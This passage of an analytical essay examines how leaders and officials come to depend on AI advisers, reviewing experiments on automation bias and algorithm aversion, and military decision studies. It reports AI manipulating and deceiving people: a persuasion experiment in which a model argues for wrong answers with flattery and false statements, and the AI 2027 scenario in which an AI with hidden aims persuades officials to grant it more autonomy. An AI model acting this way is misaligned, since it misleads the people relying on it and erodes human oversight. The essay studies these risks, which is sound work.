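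Advanced AI can still be turned off. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, an opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire, says that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not screen users by nationality, and that the restrictions caused widespread uncertainty in the cybersecurity market. The models were new and few institutions can have reorganised themselves around them, so the shutdown caused less disruption than it would have after four years of use.

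The episode suggests another danger for countries that buy their AI abroad. If the prime minister's system came from a foreign company, that company's government could order it to cut off her access, and on the night of the freighter she would have neither the system nor the staff it replaced.

### When every agency asks the same model

On that night the defence minister's assessment agreed with the prime minister's because both came from the same system. American agencies may end up in a similar position. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an essay, apparently by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, predicting that the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services will rely on the same foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which more specialised software runs. Their reports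 could then all agree because they were produced with the same models and much of the same data. The essay calls this "synthetic consensus".

A little arithmetic shows how much a leader could lose. Suppose three agencies each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time, and both answers are equally likely at the outset. If the agencies work independently and all say yes, the chance that they are right is

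0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 98.5 percent.

If all three agencies repeat the output of one model that is right 80 percent of the time, the answer they agree on has an 80 percent chance of being right, the same as a single report. If they repeat the model on half of all questions and work independently on the rest, an answer they agree on has about an 86 percent chance of being right. So even partial reliance on the same model removes most of the benefit of having three agencies. The leader will also find it hard to know which figure applies, since three matching reports look much the same in each case.

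A single AI-generated figure can also hide disagreement. The essay recalls the night in 2011 when Barack Obama's advisers, working from largely the same data, gave him different estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad. It imagines an AI system that merges their views into a probability of 63.7 percent. An average of 60 percent can come from ten advisers who all say 60, or from five who say 90 and five who say 30. If they are split, some are probably assuming something the others reject, and the president could ask what it is.

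Danielsson and Uthemann see the same problem between a regulator and the firms it supervises. If a bank does something harmful on a system's recommendation, a regulator that uses the same system may not recognise the harm. Danielsson and Uthemann advise authorities to use different systems from the firms, and to consult several vendors on important questions. Consulting several vendors would help less if they all trained their models on similar data. Danielsson and Uthemann also count conflicting answers as a drawback of running several systems, but a leader could learn from the disagreement, as she can when human advisers disagree.

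These arguments do not establish how often agencies that share a model would make the same mistake, which is an empirical question. Agencies that rely on human analysts also sometimes share mistakes, as American intelligence agencies did about Iraq's weapons in 2002. The arithmetic shows only that a government should trust its agencies' agreement less after moving them onto one model.

### Whether a flatterer can capture anyone

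Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) also warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". This seems to count against dependency capture, because a leader whose AI repeats what she already thinks is leading the AI. She may be fooling herself, but the country still gets the decision she wanted.

The objection is right about some cases. One way to identify them is to check whether the advice changes when the leader changes her mind. If the prime minister had leaned towards leaving the strait open, and the system had then argued just as fluently for that, she would have been free to decide otherwise and nobody would have captured her, though she would still have had no way of learning that she was wrong. If the system had recommended closure however she put the question, flattery could not explain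 the advice.

Public reports rarely give enough detail to apply this test. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad's *قبل الضغط على الزناد* ("Before Pulling the Trigger") relays a TIME report that Donald Trump spent hours asking the chatbot Grok how Venezuelans might react to the arrest of their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Grok's answers, Maduro was very unpopular and some Venezuelans might welcome his fall. The United States captured him weeks later. Grok's answers may have persuaded Trump, reassured him about a plan he already favoured, or made no difference. It would help to know whether Trump asked about the case against the arrest and, if so, how Grok responded.

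An AI system that flatters analysts can help to capture the leader they work for. In a large organisation, the person typing the question is more often a junior analyst than the leader. If the system agrees with the analyst's hunch, the hunch moves up the chain of command as a well-written assessment. In the spring of 2026, American forces set out to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false AI-assisted report, according to CNN reporting relayed in The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Nothing suggests that flattery caused that error, but the case shows how far an AI-assisted report can travel. A leader who receives ten assessments based on analysts' hunches may be acting on the assumptions of people she has never met, and those assessments will stay the same even if she changes her own mind.

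The essay that Head Topics summarises proposes building AI as a "benevolent antagonist" that looks for the strongest competing explanations and separates facts from inferences. That would probably reduce flattery, but a leader who got the cases for and against closing the strait from one system would still depend on that system for all her evidence.

### Obedient machines

Other writers expect AI to give leaders more power over their governments. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* compares civil servants to ballast, because their numbers and continuity resist sudden change. If AI replaced many of them, a president could change how the whole government behaves at once. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that institutional leaders could have an AI workforce made loyal to them alone.

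Those warnings concern whether a government carries out its leader's orders, whereas dependency capture concerns whether she can judge which orders to give. A reform that makes officials more obedient could also leave a prime minister less able to judge her orders, since the official who delays an order may be the one who knows it is a mistake. Danielsson and Uthemann mention EURISKO, an AI program that beat its human competitors at a naval wargame in the 1980s by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. They remark that if a human admiral tried this without political backing, his junior officers would stop him.

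Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have had to take some account of their citizens because they relied on them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that AI could weaken that reliance. Much of the argument concerns citizens' loss of influence over the state, but it also covers politicians. They would still ostensibly make the decisions, but AI systems would increasingly advise them on what legislation to pass, how to write it and even what the existing law is. Officials who tried to review the advice might need yet more AI to understand it. This is close to dependency capture across a whole government, and it could happen without a crisis.

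Kulveit and colleagues support the argument with an analogy to rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil and can therefore neglect their citizens. The analogy fits a state's reliance on people for taxes better than its reliance on them for judgment, because the ruler of an oil state still has human advisers who can disagree with him.

One might also object that an honest AI that shares the prime minister's aims would prevent this, because it should tell her in her second year that she is about to lose her policy unit and ought to keep it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because competition displaces those who resist handing over their work. This reply is stronger for an entire economy, where resisting could be ruinous, than for a prime minister's office. Employing 40 analysts there costs very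 little compared with a defence budget, and it is hard to see a rival state gaining much by saving the money. Leaders could probably keep their own sources of advice, even if the world otherwise went the way Kulveit and colleagues fear.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, depicts a much faster loss of control. In one of its two endings, an American oversight committee keeps using a suspect AI system because China is close behind. Officials come to trust the system's successor, which is far more persuasive than any human, as an adviser. It uses the race with China to argue for more autonomy, and the officials approve. The AI in this scenario has hidden aims of its own. The scenario illustrates how officials could keep formal authority after losing effective authority, but it isn't evidence that this will happen.

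### Whether an institution can recover

Kulveit and colleagues think humanity's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. Biswas's simulation gives some reason to doubt that the habit of accepting AI answers is itself permanent. At each of 100 steps, every simulated user faces a new task and solves it alone, accepts the AI's answer, or verifies that answer. Users compare each choice's expected payoff minus the effort it takes. In the version with social feedback, accepting an answer unchecked becomes more attractive when more of a user's neighbours did so at the previous step. With this feedback, the share of tasks on which users verify the AI's answer falls from 0.292 to 0.004.

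Such a collapse would amount to lock-in if careless users stayed careless under conditions in which careful users stayed careful. Biswas looked for this by starting some populations with low trust in the AI and others with high trust. At every strength of social pressure, the two ended up in the same place. The main model therefore showed no lock-in. It appeared only in a simplified version with strong social coupling, where the share u of users who accept answers unchecked settles at a solution of

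u = σ(θ(su − c)).

Here s is the strength of social pressure, c is the advantage of being careful, θ measures how sharply people respond to differences in payoff, and σ is a function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Two stable outcomes can exist only if θs is greater than 4 and c lies within a certain range. With θ at 10 and s at 0.6, that range runs from about 0.26 to 0.34. If c is 0.3, an office where either 7 or 93 percent of people accept answers unchecked will stay near that level. To make the 93 percent office careful, a manager would have to raise c above 0.34 for a while. The office would then stay careful even if c returned to 0.3. The main model did not behave this way even when θ was 30, partly because its users differ from one another.

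Making checks easier raised verification only from a low of 0.04 to 0.12, while a large amount of visible checking by colleagues raised it from the same low to 1.00. A minister who wanted her staff to check again might therefore achieve more by having senior officials check openly than by buying better tools.

All of this concerns habits. Under the rules Biswas describes, users who stop verifying keep their skills and their jobs, and the original cables remain available. A real ministry that wanted to go back would have to hire and train people, and pay for them alongside the system they were meant to check. If rebuilding the policy unit took three years, a government that noticed the loss in quiet times could reverse it, but the prime minister could not do so in the hour before the convoy arrived. The loss would be permanent only if something else blocked the rebuilding, such as a shortage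 of people able to train new analysts, or competition so fierce that no government could spend three years on it.

Biswas expects verification in real workplaces to erode gradually, which is harder to notice than a sudden collapse. A government could therefore fail to rebuild it while that is still easy, because no one has realised that it needs rebuilding.

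## Laboratory experiments on reliable advice and human checking

Psychologists began testing how people work with reliable machines decades before language models existed. For dependency capture, the main question is whether people check less after a system has been right. Few experiments measure checking directly. Older experiments mostly count how many of a machine's failures people catch, and newer ones count how often people accept its answer. Neither count quite measures checking, since someone can examine advice carefully and still accept it.

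### Steady automation and busy operators

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, and for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant share were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions the routine missed.

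People seem to have grown careless more because the automation was steady than because it was accurate, since the constant group included people whose automation was always poor. A prime minister might therefore become less careful about checking a system that consistently misses one important cable a week. A system whose quality visibly varied might keep her officials more alert, though governments would not buy one for that reason.

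The effect disappeared when people only had to monitor the system, and they caught its failures very efficiently however reliable it was. This is encouraging for a government that pays two officials only to compare the briefing with the cables, although a two-hour simulation can't show whether they would still be alert after two years. The prime minister has other work to do, so she is more like the people who also had to steer and manage fuel.

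In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without a computer aid in another simulated flight task. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and people who had it did worse at monitoring than people who did not. They missed events that the aid failed to announce (errors of omission) and followed its wrong recommendations even when valid instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

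The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The first result fits the simple model of when checking is worth the effort. The second suggests that two officials with the same evidence and workload could check AI advice quite differently if their attitudes to AI differ.

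### Current AI systems and visible track records

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people respond to a language model's record of accuracy. Participants answered 30 puzzles about physics, probability, logic and facts, which people in a trial run got right 47 percent of the time. They then discussed five of the puzzles with an adviser by text and answered those again. The adviser was a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for a given answer, whether or not it was true. In the first four discussions it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

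The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each round, while the 128 in the second did not. Both groups were unsure of their answer to the fifth puzzle, and the AI's answer to it was right for about half of them. The third experiment randomly assigned students to learn the answers or not. Its fifth puzzle was one they had answered correctly, with 95 percent confidence on average, and the AI then argued for the wrong answer. The table shows the share of students who ended up with the AI's answer in the fifth round.

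| Jones and colleagues | AI had been always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, learned the answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, did not learn them | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, learned the answers | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct, did not learn them | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people did not learn the correct answers, the AI's record made no significant difference to their willingness to accept its advice. Those who had received four wrong answers in a row were about as willing to accept the fifth as those who had received four right ones. A leader who asks what would have happened if a strait had stayed open does not learn the correct answer either.

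The third row is the closest the experiments come to dependency capture. The AI gave good advice four times, people saw that it was good, and two-thirds of them then gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Among people who had received equally good advice but had not learned that it was good, 38 percent gave up a correct answer. Jones and colleagues do not test that difference separately, but because people were assigned to the groups at random, it suggests that a visible record of success can lead people to follow an AI against their own better judgment.

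In other respects, the results don't fit well with the idea that trust is earned slowly. In the first experiment, participants sided with the AI that was always right in 80 percent of disagreements in the first round, before anyone had seen it succeed, and in 95 percent in the fourth. For the AI that was right half the time, the rate fell from 77 to 54 percent. In a later experiment with GPT-5, the rate for the accurate AI rose from 83 to 90 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start with high trust in AI and lose it when they see errors. Trust also had little room to grow, because the rates started at around 80 percent.

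If leaders are like these students, the model in which a prime minister initially expects half of the recommendations to fail overstates her caution. She would be more like the leader who expects one failure in twenty and stops checking after 30 successes. Warnings may not help much either, since the instructions told participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

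Knowledge helped more. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the AI would persuade 82 percent of people who were right but only 50 percent confident, and 60 percent of those who were right and 90 percent confident. For people who were wrong, the same rise in confidence made much less difference. So confidence seems to protect people mainly when they know something. That is a reason to worry about loss of skill, because officials who no longer understand foreign navies may lack the knowledge they need to resist a bad assessment.

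These experiments provide less evidence about whether people stop checking, because participants were not supposed to look anything up and the researchers excluded those who admitted doing so. Participants could only think for themselves and question the adviser, much like the prime minister on the night of the freighter.

### Carrying trust from one task to another

A crisis differs from routine work, so it matters whether trust in an AI carries over from one task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, the 240-person experiment in which trust ratings often stayed the same. Each person did ten rounds of checking grammar, ten of planning travel and ten of answering questions about pictures, in varying order. A scripted AI was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent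 on pictures. In every round, people chose whether to let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

A person who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher, although the tasks had little in common. This suggests that people make the reference-class error, but only mildly. Suppose the prime minister would otherwise give the system a 50 percent chance of being right about a naval crisis, and routine work has raised her estimate of its accuracy to 98.75 percent. At the experiment's rate of carryover, she would begin the crisis with an estimate of about 64 percent. Given the costs assumed earlier and a skilled staff, she should still order a check.

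The model therefore exaggerates the error if leaders behave like these participants. But leaders may carry over more trust from one task to another. A grammar exercise is clearly different from a travel plan, while the news of two failed cables may arrive in the same two-page briefing as the port strike. Four years of good briefings may also build more trust than ten rounds of picture questions.

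The odds that a person let the AI answer rose by 17 to 20 percent for each 10 points of extra belief in its accuracy. Among people with the same opinion of the AI, the odds were about 14 percent lower for each 10 points of extra confidence in their own ability. If the second relationship is causal, a prime minister who loses faith in her own analysts will defer more to the system even though her opinion of it has not changed.

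On average, people revised their estimates about half as far as implied by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. The later reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues tried to separate inertia from learning. Most estimates did not move at all, but those that did moved about 95 percent as far as the rule implied. Counting only the estimates that moved makes people look more responsive, so the 95 percent figure does not show that they reason like statisticians. But the average combines two different behaviours, and a leader who ignores most of the evidence needs a different remedy from one who gives all of it too little weight.

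People who never changed an estimate of the AI's accuracy in 30 rounds finished each task an average of 29.5 points away from the true figure, compared with 21.1 points for everyone else. Both groups had seen equally surprising feedback. Some of those who never changed an estimate may have changed their minds without moving the slider, but probably not all of them did.

### What a visible failure does to trust

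A sharp loss of trust after one mistake can be perfectly rational. Suppose a leader thinks an AI is right 80 percent of the time and gives this opinion the weight of ten observed cases. After one failure, Bayes' rule puts her estimate at 8/11, or 73 percent. She then needs to see four successes to return to 80 percent. In general, if her estimate before the failure was p, recovery takes

p/(1 − p)

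successes. At 95 percent that is 19, and at 99 percent it is 99.

By the same arithmetic, a late failure may not change what this leader does. If she has seen 390 successes and no failures, her estimate is 99.5 percent, and one failure lowers it to about 99.3. With the costs in the earlier example, she would resume routine checks only after four failures in a row.

An ideal learner's final estimate doesn't depend on the order of successes and failures, so an early error lowers her estimate more when it happens but not in the end. Real people may differ, but the evidence is mixed. Biswas and colleagues found that participants changed their estimates in about 37 percent of cases in the first three rounds of a task and in 29 to 33 percent later, which suggests that early evidence has somewhat more influence. Their original paper also cites work by Schreiner and colleagues in which people gave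 the latest outcome the most weight. Neither Jones nor Biswas compared the effects of the same error made early and late.

Another reason an early failure could matter more in government is that a leader who abandons the system in its first month will never see the successes that might have changed her mind.

Algorithm aversion, named by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, is the main finding against dependency capture. Biswas and colleagues summarise it as people losing more trust in an algorithm after a few visible errors than Bayes' rule would justify. If leaders generally reacted like this, they would go back to their old advisers after an embarrassing forecast and seldom depend on an AI long enough to lose decision authority to it.

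The experiment with GPT-5 directly compared AI and human advisers. Of the American adults Jones and colleagues recruited online, 263 made decisions with advice from either the AI or another participant. After four rounds of good advice, the AI persuaded 90 percent of people in the last round. When two of the four earlier pieces of advice had been wrong, it persuaded 55 percent. Human advisers persuaded 51 percent after four rounds of good advice and 45 percent after two errors, a difference that was not statistically significant.

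Errors reduced the AI's influence far more than they reduced people's, as one would expect from algorithm aversion. But an AI that had been wrong half the time was still about as persuasive as a human who had always been right. The human advisers were not experts, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Some defended correct answers with invented facts, which is unlikely to have helped their credibility. A foreign minister with 30 years' experience would presumably have been more persuasive.

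Aversion seems most likely when errors become visible quickly and people have an alternative they trust. Ibrahim and colleagues list overconfidence in one's own ability, past errors and general discomfort with machines among its causes. Complacency seems more likely when people are busy and errors stay hidden. A government could move from one situation to the other without any change in its leader's character. In her first year, the prime minister could respond to a bad forecast by going back to the policy unit, but by her fourth she might distrust the system just as much and have nobody else to ask.

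A leader who notices that an AI adviser is failing may still not know why. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people whose AI was always wrong thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The second explanation was true. Which explanation a government believes could determine whether it calls the vendor or the intelligence service.

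### Alerts, recommended actions and haste

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, as they played full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked the same moments as important, and in the rest it gave no help. Chess programs are so much better than people that there was little risk of bad advice.

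Recommended moves improved play most at the moment the AI gave them. But on the following moves, without advice, players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Poulidis and colleagues call this the "uncharted waters" effect. Alerts helped less at first, but players who received them thought harder and played better afterwards. For expert players, alerts provided more than 70 percent of the benefit of recommended moves. Both kinds of help were better than none, so the experiment doesn't support withholding AI from leaders in a crisis.

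The chess research suggests that good advice can leave people worse prepared for the next decision. Suppose the prime minister closes the strait as the system recommends, and the convoy stops just outside it. If the system can't help with that, she must work out her next move from a position she reached by following advice rather than her own reasoning. An alert that the boarding and the cable failures might be connected would have made her think about the position earlier. But chess players can see the whole board, unlike a leader in a crisis, and beginners benefited less from alerts than experts did. An alert would be of little use to a leader whose government could no longer interpret it.

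Alerts also don't help with information the AI misses. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people planned events and could get advice from an AI whose output left out important information. Few verified the advice. People who did not ask for advice or did not receive it wrote less detailed plans, but were more likely to include the missing information. Some of them had chosen to work alone, so they may have been better planners to begin with. But the AI's longer and more polished plans seem to have made the omission harder to see, a problem that also arises when a briefing leaves out a decisive cable.

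Time pressure matters in a crisis, but the evidence on its effects is limited. None of these experiments gave one group an hour and another group a day to decide whether to trust the same advice. The flight simulations show that competing tasks make people worse at catching failures, and the labelling experiment shows that people make fewer corrections when correcting takes effort. A deadline probably has similar effects, because each minute spent checking leaves less time for other work. Poulidis and colleagues recommend explicit instructions when speed matters more than reflection, as when a warning system tells a pilot to turn to avoid another aircraft. That advice makes sense for avoiding collisions, where engineers can test the system thousands of times, but less sense for a naval confrontation.

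### Feeling responsible and paying attention

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* argues that AI weakens people's feeling of responsibility, which it distinguishes from legal and moral liability. That feeling might otherwise lead a leader to check advice regardless of its record. In one of its authors' studies, people who trusted a self-driving car more were less likely to stay aware enough of the road to take over in an emergency.

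The same study gives some reason to doubt that a sense of responsibility would be enough. Respondents generally accepted that they were responsible when using a self-driving car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong. The study measured intentions, and people may act differently in a real emergency. Even so, a prime minister could sincerely accept the blame for a war and still not read the cables, and a stronger sense of duty would not bring back the officials who used to read them for her.

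### Persuasion without a track record

An AI may also win people over by arguing well. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Jones and colleagues point out that people in persuasion experiments often encounter the AI for the first time, so its success with them must come from something other than a track record.

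In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues separated the effect of the AI's record from the effect of its arguments. Some participants had a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a single line stating which answer was correct. In the last round, conversation persuaded 42 percent of people to adopt a wrong answer, and the bare line persuaded 17 percent. Among people who learned the correct answers, a good record raised the share persuaded from 6 to 25 percent with the bare line and from 21 to 67 percent with conversation. The increase was larger for conversation in percentage points, but the increases in odds did not differ significantly. A good record can therefore lead people to follow advice that comes with no argument.

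A persuaded leader believes that closing the strait is right, while a captured leader may approve it despite serious doubts. Teaching leaders to resist rhetoric would therefore help against persuasion but do little against capture. An AI could both persuade and capture a leader, for example by convincing her in her second year that she no longer needs a policy unit.

It is not clear what makes AI so persuasive. In Jones and colleagues' analysis, conversations that the AI opened with flattery had about two and a half times the odds of success. But GPT-5 was still highly persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for the older GPT-4.5 on the same puzzles. Both models made false statements in almost every conversation in which they had to defend a wrong answer. An honest adviser that had made a mistake might have expressed some doubt,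 so these experiments may overstate how often people would follow such an adviser.

### From students to prime ministers

The participants had little to gain by being right. Most people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were psychology students earning course credit, and Biswas and colleagues offered a bonus of up to £3. A leader deciding whether to risk a war has far more reason to think hard, so these experiments may overstate how readily she would defer.

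The sessions were also short, which probably biases the results in the other direction. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes. None of these experiments lasted long enough for people to lose skills, or for a government to dismiss analysts or reorganise a ministry around the AI, so they show how people treat advice while their own abilities are intact.

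Leaders may also have different temperaments. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. A head of government might also enjoy it, or might be very sure of herself, which helps only if she is right. Knowing more about AI does not obviously help either. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people with higher AI literacy trusted the system slightly more before they had seen it do anything.

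The most useful experiment still to be run would give people a long series of good recommendations that they could check at a price, then raise the stakes without warning. Studies at West Point and in nine countries have at least used national security decisions instead of puzzles.

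## Experiments and simulations with national security decisions

If the model of dependency capture is right, an AI's good record on routine tasks should make officers more likely to accept a bad recommendation from it. Researchers have tested soldiers, experts and ordinary citizens with scenarios involving aircraft, air strikes and a blockade of Taiwan, and many participants resisted the AI's advice. But hardly any of them had worked with the AI before, so the experiments are better evidence of how leaders would treat an AI adviser in their first weeks with it than after several years.

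### Friend or foe in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds in each of ten rounds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

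After participants answered, they usually got a second opinion from a "team member" and could then keep or change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The advice was right in half of the conditions and wrong in the rest.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they got advice. Horowitz and Kahn also measured each person's background in AI, based on their knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the least background had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people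 who know a little about a subject are especially overconfident. In this interpretation, beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and experts strike a better balance.

The curve is shallow, and its upper end is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Switching answers is also not the same as overreliance, because someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. In the practice rounds, the average person identified 53 percent of the aircraft correctly, which is hardly better than guessing.

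A better measure is how often people switched in the right direction. Among those who had done badly in practice, people with little background in AI went from a wrong answer to a right one in about 50 percent of the switches that mattered, compared with nearly 70 percent for people with a lot. So knowing about AI seems to have helped people judge when to take its advice.

Skill at the task made people less likely to change their answers. Those who got every practice round right switched after 18 percent of the AI's suggestions, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. Even the best performers switched more often for a well-trained human analyst (about 24 percent of the time) than for a well-tested AI (about 20 percent). A capable minister might likewise defer more readily to an experienced admiral than to software, provided an admiral is still available to advise her.

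### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 took part in return for a tiny grade bonus. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | Cadets | Public |
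|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, unadjusted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Net agreement that AI is more accurate than people | −7 points | +27 points |

The two rows on wrong advice differ mainly in which rounds they count. The unadjusted figures appear to be shares of all the easier rounds in which the AI gave advice, right or wrong. The adjusted figures cover only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and allow for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They better measure how often people follow bad advice. Their 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, do not overlap.

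Even the adjusted figures may understate the gap between cadets and the public, because bad advice can mislead only someone who was initially right, and the cadets were right more often. If both groups did as well in these rounds as in the practice rounds, and half of the advice was wrong, bad advice led cadets to abandon about 10 percent of their correct answers and the public to abandon about 35 percent.

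The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to believe. Kahn and colleagues conclude from them that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about 44 percent of rounds, or about 519 cases. The analysis has almost as many, 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy plane and kept her answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected its advice, so the real rate of aversion could be much lower.

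It is also unclear why the cadets were harder to mislead. Kahn and colleagues tentatively credit their military training and education in AI. But in their statistical model, neither background in AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice, while being a cadet did. That could reflect military training, but the cadets differed from the public in other ways. They attended an American military academy, whereas the public came from nine countries, and more than half of the cadets invited did not take part. The public also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and by then many more people had seen a chatbot make things up. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, which is true, but trust in an AI's identification of one could easily have changed in three years.

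The cadets' reaction to the adviser's reputation may be the most important result for dependency capture. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and outside the experiment it usually would be. In the experiment, though, the description was worthless, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. A prime minister who thought like a cadet would be careful with a new system and relax once it had proved itself, as the model of dependency capture predicts. After four years of good briefings, that prime minister would have a much stronger reason to relax than the cadets, who had read only one sentence about testing.

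The task also made it easier to judge independently than it is in her office. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas she reads the system's recommendation first and has no earlier answer to defend. In the easier rounds, they could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. Her situation is more like the harder rounds, in which one of the three identifying features was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their test of automation bias because nobody could verify the advice. In the nine-country study, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in the harder rounds.

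The cadets were completing a survey, which took a median of 12 minutes, and their decisions could not start a real war. Kahn and colleagues add that they could not test errors of omission and that older officers may behave differently. They also warn that standing orders could direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. Even careful officers would then follow bad advice because their job required it.

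### Soldiers deciding whether to shoot

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky used a more realistic tool in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a close replica of an AI system that militaries use for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The difference was largest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

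This is probably the best evidence against the idea that people readily defer to AI in war, because the participants were military personnel and were most cautious about the AI when more lives were at stake. But it doesn't show that they approved the right strikes. Suppose officers should approve half of the strikes proposed by human analysts and half of those proposed by the AI, but they approve 80 percent of the analysts' strikes and 70 percent of the AI's. They would be averse to the AI and still approve far too many of its strikes.

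The gap between the AI and the human officers disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the abstract, such explanations also made people evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. That would be an improvement if the details helped them find mistakes. But the gap's disappearance also suggests that a few lines of supporting data may be enough to remove people's extra caution towards a machine.

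Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study, and he worries more about the pace of AI targeting. In his illustration, a human-led process might find a hundred legitimate targets in a year, while an AI could produce fifty a day. At that pace, an officer who began with no opinion of the system and saw nothing go wrong would need less than two days to reach 78 successes, the point at which she should stop checking under the simple model of checking.

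In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets short films in which a stranger approached friendly troops. The cadets controlled a simulated gun and were supposed to shoot only if they could positively identify hostile intent. In some films, labels like those of an AI vision system named the objects on the screen, correctly or incorrectly. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the cadets made the right decision.

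The participants had room to improve. In one set of films, they were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, but correct labels did not noticeably improve their decisions. With only 81 people watching 12 clips each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, and they suggest that the warning made the cadets sceptical. The warning probably doesn't fully explain their scepticism, because Jones and colleagues gave their students a similar one and most of them still deferred to the AI. But those students were often unsure of the answer to a puzzle, while the cadets could see the stranger for themselves. Dobos and colleagues also suspect that people trust their own eyes over a machine's account of the same scene. The prime minister cannot see what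 is happening in the strait and has only a briefing to go on.

### One more voice at the table

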